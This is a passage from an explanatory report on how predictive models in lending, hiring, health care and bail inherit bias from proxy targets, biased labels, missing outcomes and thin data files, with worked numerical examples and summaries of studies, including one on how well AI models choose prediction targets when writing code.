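The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 of its own patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Obermeyer's team and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and training process but changed the prediction target from future cost to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Neither part of the index measures need perfectly, and weighting them requires a judgement about how much cost should count relative to health. Choosing to predict cost alone had already involved that judgement,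 though no one had discussed it.

Doctors' discretion was a much weaker remedy. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Enrolling the same number by predicted illness would have raised the share to 29.2%.

Later work has tried to make the choice of target easier to check. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a tool called AEquity on the same three candidate targets. A sample of 1,024 patients, balanced by race, was enough to identify the least biased target. A firm with a small pilot dataset could compare targets before building anything, though only those it had recorded.

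The inputs matter too, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) re-examined the care-management case to study them. When the target is a proxy, an extra input can help a model predict the proxy but make it worse at predicting the goal. For example, patients who live far from a clinic may see doctors less often and so have lower medical costs. Adding distance to the model would then make its cost forecasts more accurate while lowering the scores of sick people in remote places.

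However, agreement between two targets means little if they share the same error. Jacobs and Wallach point out that two reoffending scores will tend to agree if both treat arrests as crimes. Similarly, a shop assistant's sales and her manager's rating of her may both be low because she works the quietest shift.

### Five sources of error in a target

In the equation, a single error term covers every difference between the measure and the goal. Guerdan and colleagues divide this error into five sources, according to how the data were produced. Outcome measurement error, the mismatch between measure and construct, can affect any model. The other four arise only when a firm's earlier decisions influenced the outcomes it recorded, which is normal in business.

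The table applies the five sources to two common business targets. A retail chain uses sales per employee to decide whom to hire. The invented lender uses customer lifetime value, the total profit a firm expects from a customer over the whole relationship, to decide who gets a cheap second loan.

| Source | Sales per employee | Customer lifetime value |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error: the measure misses the goal | Busy shifts raise sales whatever the employee's skill | Profit depends on the rates and fees that the lender set, as well as on the customer |
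| Intervention effects: an earlier decision changed the outcome | Coaching raised some employees' sales | Earlier offers led some customers to borrow more |
| Selective labels: the outcome exists only for people whom the firm let through | Rejected applicants have no sales record | Refused applicants have no lifetime value |
| Selection bias: earlier decisions favoured some kinds of people | The chain hired only the most experienced applicants from group B | The lender accepted few customers from group B |
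| Confounding: something missing from the data affected both the decision and the outcome | Managers coached the employees who seemed keenest | Branch staff made offers to customers who mentioned a pay rise |

Suppose the chain's employees in A and B are equally skilled and would each bring in $100 an hour on a typical shift. More of B's members have to collect children from school, so more of them work the quiet weekday mornings. The records show $110 an hour for A and $90 for B, so b_A = +10 and b_B = −10. Application forms ask which hours people can work, so the model learns to predict less for applicants like those in B. With a cut-off of $100, the chain hires someone from A who would bring in $90 on a typical shift and rejects someone from B who would bring in $105.

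The chain's forecast may be correct, since new recruits from B will probably work quiet mornings as well, but it then describes the shift more than the person. A better target would be each employee's sales relative to those of other staff on the same shift. This works only if members of both groups work each kind of shift. If everyone on weekday mornings belongs to B, the analyst can't tell from the records whether sales are low because the shift is quiet or because the staff are weak.

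Customer lifetime value is a more awkward target because it depends partly on how the lender treats the customer. Suppose customers in both groups would bring in $1,000 on average if the lender treated them alike, but it has offered second loans mainly to A. Its books show $1,000 for A and $700 for B. If it now reserves cheap loans for customers with a predicted value above $900, a customer in A needs a true value above $900 to qualify, while one in B needs more than $1,200. The lender needs to know what each customer would bring in after receiving the offer, but it has observed this only for customers who received one. It could learn more by making the offer to a random sample of customers from both groups.

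### When an AI model writes the analysis

Analysts increasingly ask AI models to write predictive code, which can leave the AI to decide what the code predicts. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested how eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic handle intervention effects. One task concerned a job-training programme meant for the people who would earn least without it. Past trainees' recorded earnings include whatever the training added, so a model fitted to everyone's earnings may underestimate how much such people need help. One accepted solution is to fit the model only to people who did not receive the training, which assumes that nothing outside the data influenced both who was trained and how much they earned. The other tasks concerned calls to a child-welfare hotline and a care-management programme, the latter with synthetic patient records that Obermeyer's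 team had published.

Zhang and Coston collected 9,240 model responses and varied how much the request explained. With no guidance, six models tested in August 2026 wrote suitable code in 20% of job-training responses and in none of the child-welfare or health-care responses. Five newer models, tested in September, did so in 78% of job-training responses, 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of health-care responses. Zhang and Coston suspect the models did best on job training because researchers have studied that dataset so widely.

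In 57% of the newer models' unguided child-welfare responses, the text mentioned that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but the code did not account for this. Most of those responses did warn the reader. When the request explained in ordinary language how the decisions affected outcomes and when the firm would use the predictions, the newer models wrote suitable code in 448 of 450 responses, while the older models did so only about half the time.

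Analysts may not correct a model's choice, either. Zhang and Coston cite a randomized study at Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts selected the outcome measure that their AI agent had been instructed to favour. Zhang and Coston's own experiment does not show whether a model would object to a poor proxy, because in the health-care task they supplied cost as the outcome and did not ask the models to question it.

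## Past human decisions as training data: biased labels and missing outcomes

The insurers in the care-management case recorded costs accurately but used them as a poor proxy for need. But in many business databases, the recorded outcome is someone's judgment. For example, a personnel file shows whom a manager hired and how the manager rated them, and a claims database shows which claims an investigator marked as suspicious.

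Past decisions can affect a model in two ways. The label may be the decision itself, in which case the model learns to imitate the people who made it. Or the label may be a real event, such as a repaid loan, which the firm could observe only because somebody approved the loan. People call both "inherited" bias, but a prejudiced loan officer can lower a group's scores in the first case and raise them in the second.

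### When the judgement is the label

De-Arteaga and colleagues list three kinds of human assessment that firms use as labels: those already in their files, those that experts make specially for the model, and ratings from paid online workers. Expert judgements can be wrong. Radiologists, for example, routinely disagree about how to interpret images.

The best-known case is Amazon's recruiting tool, which marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Dastin's Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), drew on interviews with five people who knew the project. The team began work in 2014 and built 500 models for particular jobs and locations. It taught each model to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs, most of which came from men. The models gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs that appeared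 more often on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". They also downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the programs to ignore the terms it had found, but could not guarantee that the models wouldn't find others. The models also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

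The usual explanation is that the models copied a preference for men from Amazon's records. Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, point out that missing information could have had the same effect. If some quality that matters for the job doesn't show on CVs and is more common among the men who apply, a model will use signs of sex as a substitute for it, even if every past hiring decision was sound. Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened at Amazon.

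Employers use a hiring tool from the vendor pymetrics in which applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random profiles in its database. The employer's past choices therefore supply the positive labels, and the model rates applicants as promising if they play like current staff.

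Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. At 10.6% of positions, Black applicants' selection rate was below four fifths of the highest group's, by a statistically significant margin, and those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. These disparities arose even though pymetrics tries to remove them from each model and the games don't overtly contain demographic information. The researchers did not trace the disparities to a cause or measure whether the games predict job performance. The cause may be the choice of model employees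 or the games themselves.

An employer can avoid training on its own files by asking a general-purpose AI model to read CVs, but such a model has learned from text that contains stereotypes. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) audited eight AI platforms using matched fictitious CVs and found racial and gender bias that varied with the role. Several platforms that seemed relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. A tool that gives all candidates similar ratings will pass a test for group differences but will not help an employer choose between them.

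### How a false label reaches the score

The invented lender example illustrates when a model passes on a biased judgement. Suppose 800 of 1,000 borrowers repay in each group, but the collections staff again count some of B's late payers as defaulters, this time a fifth of B's 800 repayers. B's recorded repayment rate is then 64%, while A's is 80%. For simplicity, assume that nothing else in the files helps to predict repayment.

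If the inputs contain no information about group membership, the model can only give everyone the average score, (800 + 640)/2,000, or 72%. With a cut-off of 70%, the lender accepts both groups. If the inputs do reveal the group, A's applicants score 80% and B's score 64%, so the lender rejects everyone in B, even though they repay as often as A's applicants. This second model also matches the lender's records better, so a data scientist who compares the two on past cases will prefer it.

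Inputs usually reveal group membership only partly. If an applicant's inputs give a probability q that the applicant belongs to B, the predicted repayment rate is 80 − 16q percent, which is below the cut-off when q exceeds 62.5%. The lender would therefore refuse everyone from a neighbourhood where two thirds of applicants belong to B, including the third who belong to A.

Islev and colleagues prove a general version of this. They imagine two copies of an application that differ only in the group they suggest. If the labelling error depends only on a person's group, the extra gap between the scores of the two copies is

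(difference between the groups' average errors) × (difference in the probability of membership that the inputs imply)

At the lender, the extra gap is 16 × 0 when the inputs hide the group and 16 × 1 when they reveal it.

They tested the result on 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored these from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated the scores as the truth. They then added points for men, subtracted points for women, and trained models on the altered scores. The inputs were mostly text embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a document. The researchers left out the gender field, but a simple model given the embeddings of one man's application and one woman's could identify which was which 99.6% of the time. Rewriting an application to suggest the other gender, by changing names, pronouns and similar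 cues, moved the estimated probability that the applicant was male by 91 percentage points. If men gain one point and women lose one, creating a two-point gap in the labels, the formula therefore predicts a bias of 1.8 points in the models' scores. The measured bias broadly followed the prediction.

The models were slightly biased even when trained on the original scores, rating the male version of an application 0.64 points lower on average. Islev and colleagues suspect that missing information caused this, since models given more data on past academic performance showed almost no such bias.

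They found that traces of gender often remain in the embeddings even after gendered words are deleted. Instead, they have a language model score each application on hundreds of criteria written by experts, covering things such as coursework, grades and recommendation letters, and train only on those scores. This reduced the disparities and selected better applicants, as judged by the original scores. The method builds on the finding of *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that dropping inputs can help when the target is faulty, and adds a way to choose which inputs to keep. However, if the experts include a criterion that tracks gender more closely than merit, the model can use it to reproduce the bias.

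Islev and colleagues could measure the bias because they had introduced it themselves. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* describes label biases in real records as "fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data". Finding them usually takes expert review, a second measure of the outcome or a specially designed study.

### Outcomes that nobody saw

Even if the collections staff record every repayment correctly, the lender has no outcomes for the people it refused. Researchers call this problem selective labels, and Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues studied it in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In the original figures, the lender refused 200 applicants from A and 600 from B, so it doesn't know whether 20% of A and 60% of B would have repaid.

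How much the missing outcomes matter depends on how the lender made its decisions. If the lender decided by score alone and kept all the score's inputs, the accepted applicants with a given set of inputs are representative of everyone with those inputs. The model then has to extrapolate only to kinds of applicants the lender never accepted. The problem is worse if loan officers also used information that isn't in the file. For example, they may have turned down people with court judgments for debt, which the score didn't include. Accepted and refused applicants with identical files then differ in ways the model has no data on.

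Lenders have long tried to fill the gap with reject inference, which means estimating how refused applicants would have behaved and adding those estimates to the training data. Researchers have found it hard to tell whether this works, because they usually have only accepted customers to test it on. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used data from Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have refused. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of the 39,579 customers Monedo had accepted in the usual way.

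The researchers trained models on Monedo's ordinary records, handling the refused applicants in different ways, and tested them on the random sample. The table shows the share of bad loans each model would have produced, averaged over policies that accept the best-scoring 20% to 40% of applicants.

| Treatment of refused applicants in training | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|
| Count them all as defaulters | 31.4% |
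| Label them using a credit bureau's score | 25.1% |
| Label them using the lender's own model and a cut-off | 24.6% |
| Leave them out | 23.9% |
| Leave them out, but give more weight to accepted customers who are typical of all applicants | 23.5% |
| Label only those whose outcome seems clearest, in repeated rounds | 22.1% |

Counting every refusal as a default assumes that the lender never turned away a good customer. Labelling refused applicants with the lender's own model feeds any mistakes in that model back into the training data. The method in the last row, from Kozodoi and colleagues, reduces this risk by labelling only the refused applicants with very high or very low scores, and by labelling more of them as defaulters than as repayers. It then retrains the model and repeats the process until performance stops improving.

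These gains in training are modest, and the missing outcomes do more damage when a lender tests its model. In a simulation, a model's bad-loan rate was about 1% when tested on past accepted customers and 21% on new applicants, because an earlier score had already removed most of the likely defaulters from the first group. Kozodoi and colleagues propose including refused applicants in the test, using the lender's existing scores as rough probabilities of default. They draw an outcome for each refused applicant at random according to those probabilities, calculate the model's performance, and average over many draws. On Monedo's data, this cut the typical error in the estimated bad-loan rate from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. They estimate that better training would add $2.97 of profit on an average $375 loan, while better testing would add $29.27 because the lender would choose a better acceptance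 rate.

At the invented lender, the figures for group B rest on guesses about three times as many people as the figures for group A, so a wrong assumption about refused applicants would distort B's figures more. Kozodoi and colleagues did not test this, because they did not compare groups of borrowers.

### Using differences between decision-makers

Approving loans at random is expensive, and few people would accept it for decisions such as bail. Some methods instead use differences in strictness between human decision-makers. One, called contraction, starts from the cases that the most lenient decision-maker approved, whose outcomes are known. The researcher uses the model to reject the riskiest of these until the approval rate matches that of a stricter decision-maker, then compares how many approved cases went wrong under the model and under that person. Lakkaraju and colleagues, who named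 the method, tried it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. The comparison is fair only if both decision-makers received similar cases.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull go further and estimate the outcomes of a whole group, including people nobody approved. Suppose a lender assigns applicants from B to loan officers at random. One officer accepts 60% of them, and 88% of those repay. Another accepts 80%, and 84% of those repay. Repayment falls by four points for every extra 20 points of acceptance. At that rate, an officer who accepted everyone would see about 80% repay, which is the estimated repayment rate for all applicants from B. Real studies use many decision-makers and fit a line or curve through their results, separately for each group.

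*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) studies 595,186 cases in which 268 New York City judges decided whether to release defendants before trial. The city assigned judges to cases almost at random. The outcome was misconduct, meaning that a released defendant missed a court date or was arrested again. The researchers estimated that 34.6% of white and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released. They then trained an algorithm, without using race, on the defendants whom judges had released, and had it recommend release for 73% of defendants, the same share that the judges released. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, it recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants, about three quarters of the raw gap of 10.4 points.

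A simpler calculation using only released defendants gave a figure 1.2 points lower, so ignoring the missing outcomes would have understated the disparity only slightly here. But New York's judges released most defendants, and a firm that turns most people away has to extrapolate much more. The disparity was statistically distinguishable from zero only among defendants who would have committed misconduct. A check of the equal opportunity gap, which here would compare only defendants who would have behaved well, might therefore have found no disparity.

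The same team had developed the method to study the judges themselves. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022) attributed two thirds of the gap between white and Black release rates to the disparate impact of the judges' decisions, and the rest to differences in risk. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2025) used the method to correct an algorithm, and the correction removed the discrimination and made the predictions more accurate.

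A firm can use this approach only if its decision-makers vary in strictness and receive comparable cases. A lender that applies one automated score to everyone has no such variation. The method also assumes that recorded outcomes are accurate, so any racial bias in arrests carries over into the estimates of misconduct.

If every loan officer refuses a certain kind of applicant, there is no outcome data on such applicants to adjust or extrapolate from. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, suggest adding such consistent decisions to the training data as if they were outcomes, when the consistency seems to come from expertise. The officers' judgement then becomes the label again, so if they share a prejudice instead, the model will learn it.

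The problem persists with newer AI systems. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for testing a proposed system come from the decision process the system is meant to improve.

### When a stricter standard makes a group look better

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that a model trained on a prejudiced officer's loans can be biased in favor of the group the officer was prejudiced against. If the officer holds that group to a stricter standard, the members who get loans will be unusually creditworthy, and a model that learns from them will overrate the group's other applicants.

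Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply to the lender with identical files, and a loan officer interviews them. Half of each group make a strong impression, and 90% of those would repay. The other half make a fair impression, and 70% of those would repay, so the true repayment rate in both groups is 80%. The officer records nothing about the interviews. She accepts everyone from group A but only the 500 strong interviewees from group B.

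The effect on the model depends on what the lender asks it to predict.

| What the model predicts | Cases in the training data | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment | Accepted applicants only | 80% | 90% |
| The officer's decision to accept | All applicants | 100% | 50% |
| Repayment, counting refused applicants as defaulters | All applicants | 80% | 45% |

The first model favours B, the group that the officer disadvantaged. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. The other two models reproduce her prejudice because it affected their labels as well as which cases were included. Counting all of Monedo's refused applicants as defaulters was a mistake that distorted the labels in this way.

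In their general argument, the decision-maker accepts a person from A if the estimated chance of success is at least c, and a person from B only if it is at least c + t, where t measures the prejudice. The decision-maker bases the estimate on the person's file and on information not recorded in it. Among people from B with the same file, raising t excludes those with the weakest unrecorded qualities, so the average success rate of those accepted rises or stays the same. A model trained on their outcomes can therefore rate people from B more highly the more prejudiced the decision-maker was.

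This is about direction and does not mean the resulting decisions are fair. B's higher score is also a mistake. If the lender used the first model in the table and accepted all 1,000 of B's applicants, it would expect 100 defaults and get 200.

The result also depends on several conditions:

- The officer must know something useful that the file omits. If she relies only on the file, accepted applicants with a given file are no better than refused ones, and a stricter standard doesn't raise their average.
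- The recorded outcome must be accurate. If staff also record B's repayers as defaulters, the two biases push the score in opposite directions, and either could win.
- The model must be able to tell the groups apart. In the example, a model that couldn't would give everyone the average repayment rate of the 1,500 accepted applicants, which is 83%. If the inputs reveal the group partly, the effect can go either way.
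- The decision-maker must be applying a different standard to each group. Rambachan and Roth warn that other kinds of discrimination, such as stereotyping or judging one group less accurately, may lead to different conclusions.

The theorem also assumes unlimited data. A very prejudiced officer may approve too few loans to B for the lender to estimate anything well.

Prejudice can also lead to more records about a group, as when police search its members on weaker suspicion. The extra searches find contraband less often, so the group looks safer in the search data. Rambachan and Roth simulated this using records from New York City's stop-and-frisk programme, which included more than 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. They created artificial datasets by deleting some searches, so that the remaining ones showed more or less bias against African Americans. As the bias grew, a model that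 predicted what searches would find put fewer African Americans in the riskier half of the population, while models that predicted who would be searched, or that assumed unsearched people carried nothing, put more African Americans in that half.

The same could happen to an insurer's fraud model. Suppose that customer groups A and B each file 1,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. Investigators check 100 of A's claims and find 50 frauds, but check 400 of B's and find 80. A model trained only on checked claims would estimate a fraud rate of 50% for A and 20% for B. If the insurer instead assumes that all unchecked claims are honest, the rates are 5% for A and 8% for B. The insurer would reach opposite conclusions about which group to investigate, depending on how it treated the unchecked claims.

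### Interviewing the uncertain cases

A firm can also obtain the missing outcomes by deliberately approving some people it knows little about. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, estimated the effect of doing this at a large American company, using 88,666 applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs from 2016 to 2019. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their CVs alone, and nine in ten interviews did not lead to a hire.

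The researchers compared the recruiters with two algorithms. A conventional algorithm estimated each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed and chose the people with the highest estimates. An exploring algorithm added a bonus to each estimate that grew with its uncertainty. Suppose the firm has hired 100 of 1,000 past interviewees with a common background, and 2 of 25 with a rare one. The conventional algorithm compares 10% with 8% and chooses the common background. If the bonus is one standard error, the exploring algorithm compares 10.9% with 13.4% and chooses the rare one. If the next 100 interviews produce eight hires, the rare background's estimate stays at 8%, but its smaller bonus reduces the total to 10.4%, so the algorithm switches back to the common one. If they produce 15 hires, the firm has found a good source of staff that it would otherwise have ignored.

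Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. The table shows the share of people chosen for interview who were Black or Hispanic, and the estimated share of everyone chosen whom the firm would hire.

| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Share of those chosen who would be hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Conventional algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

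Both algorithms beat the recruiters by a wide margin on hiring. The exploring algorithm's gain is five points smaller than the conventional algorithm's, but its share of Black and Hispanic interviewees is almost six times as high. The exploring algorithm still raised that share above the recruiters' level when Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from its inputs. It also chose better candidates than a conventional algorithm with quotas for each group.

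These figures are estimates, because most of the applicants the algorithms preferred never had an interview. Li and colleagues checked the estimates in three ways. They compared high- and low-scoring applicants among those the firm interviewed, and they used interviewed applicants' results to estimate how similar rejected applicants would have done. They also used the random assignment of applicants to stricter and more lenient recruiters, much as Arnold's team used judges. All three checks favoured the algorithms. But the researchers did not test the algorithms in live hiring, and the algorithms could learn only from applicants whom recruiters had interviewed.

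Bias reversal depends on recruiters picking out good candidates using information missing from the data. The comparison between recruiters suggests that they were not doing this, because applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better in interviews than those chosen by lenient ones. The conventional algorithm learned from the outcomes of selected people, as in the first row of the lender's table, and it still cut Black and Hispanic representation by more than half.

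Li and colleagues define a good applicant as one whom the firm would hire, so any prejudice in its interviews or final votes would be treated as a difference in applicant quality. For the few hires with later records, the algorithms' scores were positively related to performance ratings and promotions, but managers decide those too, so they could also be biased.

Exploration does more harm in lending than in recruitment. An unsuccessful interview takes a few hours of staff time. If the invented lender approved 50 of the 600 applicants it refused from B, about 30 would default, since 40% of that class would repay. The lender would lose money, and the 30 borrowers would have debts and damaged credit records. A smaller first loan would limit the harm to both, although a customer who repays $200 may not be able to repay $5,000.

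## Groups that are predicted less well: thin files, small samples and pooled models

Even if the lender makes enough risky loans to learn how every kind of applicant repays, and its staff record every outcome correctly, its model may still predict less accurately for group B than for group A. The lender may have too few records of B's members, or many records with little information in each. It may also fit one model to everyone and so apply to B a pattern that holds mainly in A.

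### Too few records

Suppose the lender scores people only by occupation. It has made loans to 5,000 office clerks, most of them in A, and to 50 restaurant cooks, most of them in B. The true repayment rate is 80% in both occupations, and the lender accepts applicants from any occupation with an estimated rate of at least 75%. Its estimate for clerks will almost certainly be within two percentage points of the true rate, but its estimate for cooks could easily be off by ten. There is a 19% chance that fewer than 75% of those 50 cooks repaid, in which case the lender would refuse every cook who applied.

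The estimate for cooks is about as likely to be too high as too low, so it is statistically unbiased. But an overestimate doesn't change the lender's decision, because it would have accepted cooks anyway. If the estimate is too low, the lender rejects cooks and then has no new loans to them that could correct the error.

A model can predict a small group less well even when the sample is representative. The precision of its estimates for a group depends on how many of the group's members are in the data, whatever their share of the population. A lender that wants equally good estimates for a small group therefore has to collect more records from that group than a proportional sample would include.

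Pulling the estimate towards the general average helps with small samples, but it lowers the scores of small groups that repay unusually well. If 95% of the cooks had repaid, and the lender gave equal weight to their record and the general average of 80%, their score would be 87.5%, and a lender with a 90% cut-off would refuse them.

### One model for two patterns

Even with enough records of both groups, fitting a single model to them may lead to poor predictions. Suppose the lender has 9,000 past loans to A and 1,000 to B, and the model's only input is whether the applicant changed jobs in the past year. Half of each group did. Changing jobs is often a sign of trouble in A, but many people in B do seasonal work, and those who move from one employer to the next have the steadiest incomes.

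| | True repayment rate in A | True repayment rate in B | Prediction of one model for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed jobs | 70% | 90% | 72% |
| Stayed in the same job | 90% | 70% | 88% |

For each input, the prediction with the smallest total squared error is the average repayment rate of everyone with that input. Because 90% of those people are in group A, the predictions are off by 2 percentage points for A and 18 for B. With an 80% cut-off, the lender accepts the half of B that is less likely to repay and rejects the half that is more likely to.

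A common remedy is to give B's records more weight. Here, weighting both groups equally would make the model predict 80% for everyone, which would be useless for both groups. Two separate models would solve the problem, but scoring applicants by race or sex is disparate treatment. The lender could instead record whether a job is seasonal, which would let a single model fit both patterns.

### Files that contain less

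Now suppose that the lender has many records of both groups and that the same pattern holds in each. In each group, 800 of 1,000 applicants would repay. A's members have long credit histories, which let the lender split them into a half that repays 95% of the time and a half that repays 65% of the time. B's members have thin files, with few accounts or only a few years of history, which let the lender split them only into halves that repay 85% and 75% of the time. The scores are calibrated, and the labels are correct.

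| Cut-off | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Share of A's repayers accepted | Share of B's repayers accepted | Defaults in A | Defaults in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 0 | 59% | 0% | 25 | 0 |
| 80% | 500 | 500 | 59% | 53% | 25 | 75 |
| 70% | 500 | 1,000 | 59% | 100% | 25 | 200 |

No file in B is good or bad enough to stand out from the group's average, so a strict lender refuses everyone in B and a lenient lender accepts everyone. This lack of information produces an equal opportunity gap of 59 points against B under the strict cut-off and 41 points in its favour under the lenient one. Since the groups have the same base rate, the impossibility result does not make either gap unavoidable. Both gaps would disappear if B's files were as informative as A's.

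The usual measure of how well a score separates good borrowers from bad is the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen repayer has a better score than a randomly chosen defaulter, counting ties as half. The AUC is 0.5 for a score no better than chance and 1 for a perfect score. The lender's AUC is 0.73 for group A and 0.58 for group B.

### Noise in American credit scores

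Real credit scores show a smaller gap of the same kind. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit reports of 50 million Americans to marketing data, property records and information on mortgage lenders. They used names and addresses to infer who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority, and defined low-income applicants as the quarter with the lowest estimated incomes.

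Blattner and Nelson tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default among mortgage applicants. Refused applicants have no mortgage to default on, so the test instead used whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the following two years. This is an imperfect substitute. Among approved applicants who fell that far behind on another loan, 42% also did so on their mortgage. By this measure, the score's AUC was 0.805 for minority applicants and 0.863 for others. It was 0.787 for low-income applicants and 0.868 for the rest.

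The gap could come from the model or from the credit files. To find out, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 mortgage applicants, 23% of them from minorities. Training a separate model for each group should narrow the gap if the cause is a pattern specific to one group, and giving both groups equal weight should narrow it if the cause is the majority's larger numbers. The table shows the results for their most accurate model, which combines many small decision trees.

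| Model | AUC, non-minority | AUC, minority | Gap by minority status | Gap by income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore 3.0 | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 | 0.086 |
| One model for everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 | 0.077 |
| Separate model for each group | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 | 0.074 |
| One model, groups weighted equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 | 0.076 |

Neither change made much difference. The result was the same for a simple model with 35 inputs, which was worse at inferring each applicant's group. This suggests that separate models didn't fail to help merely because the flexible model had already inferred the group from its 219 inputs. The separate models also relied on similar inputs in similar ways. In American credit files, unlike in the example of the job changers, the same information therefore means roughly the same thing in each group.

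Blattner and Nelson also found that the score's AUC was 0.72 for applicants with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. They sorted applicants' files into nine types by length, past defaults and whether there was a mortgage. Differences in the mix of file types explained 46% of the accuracy gap for minority applicants and 53% for low-income applicants.

Past defaults matter at least as much as thin files in this result, which people often describe as a thin-file problem. Clean thin files were about equally common among minority applicants (14%) and others (15%), but files with a default of 90 days or more were much more common among minority applicants (53%) than others (32%). Once people have defaulted, the score is worse at separating those who will default again from those who have recovered.

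The rest of the gap was largest among applicants with no past default. Some of these applicants may have payday loans, which lenders often do not report to the main credit bureaus, but adding payday-loan records to the models did not narrow the gap. Blattner and Nelson think a more likely explanation is that minority and low-income workers have more volatile earnings, which makes a first default harder to predict from any credit file.

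### What better information would change

To estimate how much this noise costs, Blattner and Nelson built a model of a mortgage lender that combines the credit score with everything else it has on an applicant:

estimated quality = (h₁ × score + h₂ × other information + h₀ × group average) / (h₁ + h₂ + h₀)

h₁ and h₂ are the precisions of the two sources (one divided by the variance of each source's noise), and h₀ is one divided by the variance of true quality in the group. If the score were the only source and its noise varied as much as true quality does, the estimate would lie halfway between the applicant's score and the group average. Because B's files are thin, the same pull toward the average keeps B's estimates in the narrow range from 75% to 85%.

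Nobody records how precise a lender's information is, so the researchers inferred it partly from how banks respond to regulation. Under the Community Reinvestment Act, officials examine whether banks lend in poorer areas, and banks lend more freely there just before an examination. Defaults on the extra loans show how risky applicants are who would otherwise have been narrowly rejected. If a lender's information had no predictive value, these borrowers would default no more often than its average borrower. For a given approval rate, the difference is larger when the information is better.

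One study estimated that the standard deviation of the noise in credit scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. In the study's model, making the scores equally precise raised the approval rate for minority applicants from 37.4% to 45.4%, which closed about half of the gap with other applicants, whose rate was 54.5%. Nearly half of the increase came from fewer mistaken refusals.

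The abstract reports a reduction of about half for disadvantaged groups in general, but the approval rate for low-income applicants rose only from 35.7% to 36.5%, compared with 53.5% for others. Better scores would have identified more low-income applicants as poor risks. The share approved by mistake fell from 9.9% to 5.5%, while the share refused by mistake rose from 6.2% to 8.6%. The estimates for this group are also less certain, because the examinations had a weaker effect on lending to it.

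A second simulation is relevant to firms that automate decisions. When the lender used only the credit score and ignored its other information, mistaken refusals rose from 9.7% to 14.0% for minority applicants, from 6.2% to 12.6% for low-income applicants, and by less than one percentage point for other applicants.

All these figures assume that true quality and noise follow bell curves and that applicants' underlying risk stays the same. The model also leaves out interest rates, so the lender can only refuse a risky applicant, not charge them more.

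### Can a better algorithm do the same?

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, argue that a better model can help considerably even when credit files contain too little information. They used records from Experian, another credit bureau, on a representative panel of one million American households. They trained a model that combines a neural network with decision trees on one quarter's data, tested it on data from two years later, and compared it with a widely used but unnamed credit score. Both predict whether a person will fall 90 days behind on any debt within two years.

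| | AUC of the credit score | AUC of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth by income | 0.735 | 0.855 |
| Everyone else | 0.867 | 0.908 |
| Under 30 | 0.824 | 0.881 |
| 30 and over | 0.865 | 0.913 |
| Minority | 0.802 | 0.881 |
| Non-minority | 0.864 | 0.910 |

The gap by income shrank from 0.132 to 0.053, and the gap by minority status from 0.062 to 0.029. The new model was almost as accurate on thin files as on thick ones, which helped low-income people most, since 93% of them had thin files by Albanesi and Vamossy's definition. It also found creditworthy people whom the score had rated poorly. Of all the borrowers whom the score classed as subprime, 44% defaulted. The new model moved 22% of these subprime borrowers up to "near prime", and only 17% of the borrowers it moved defaulted.

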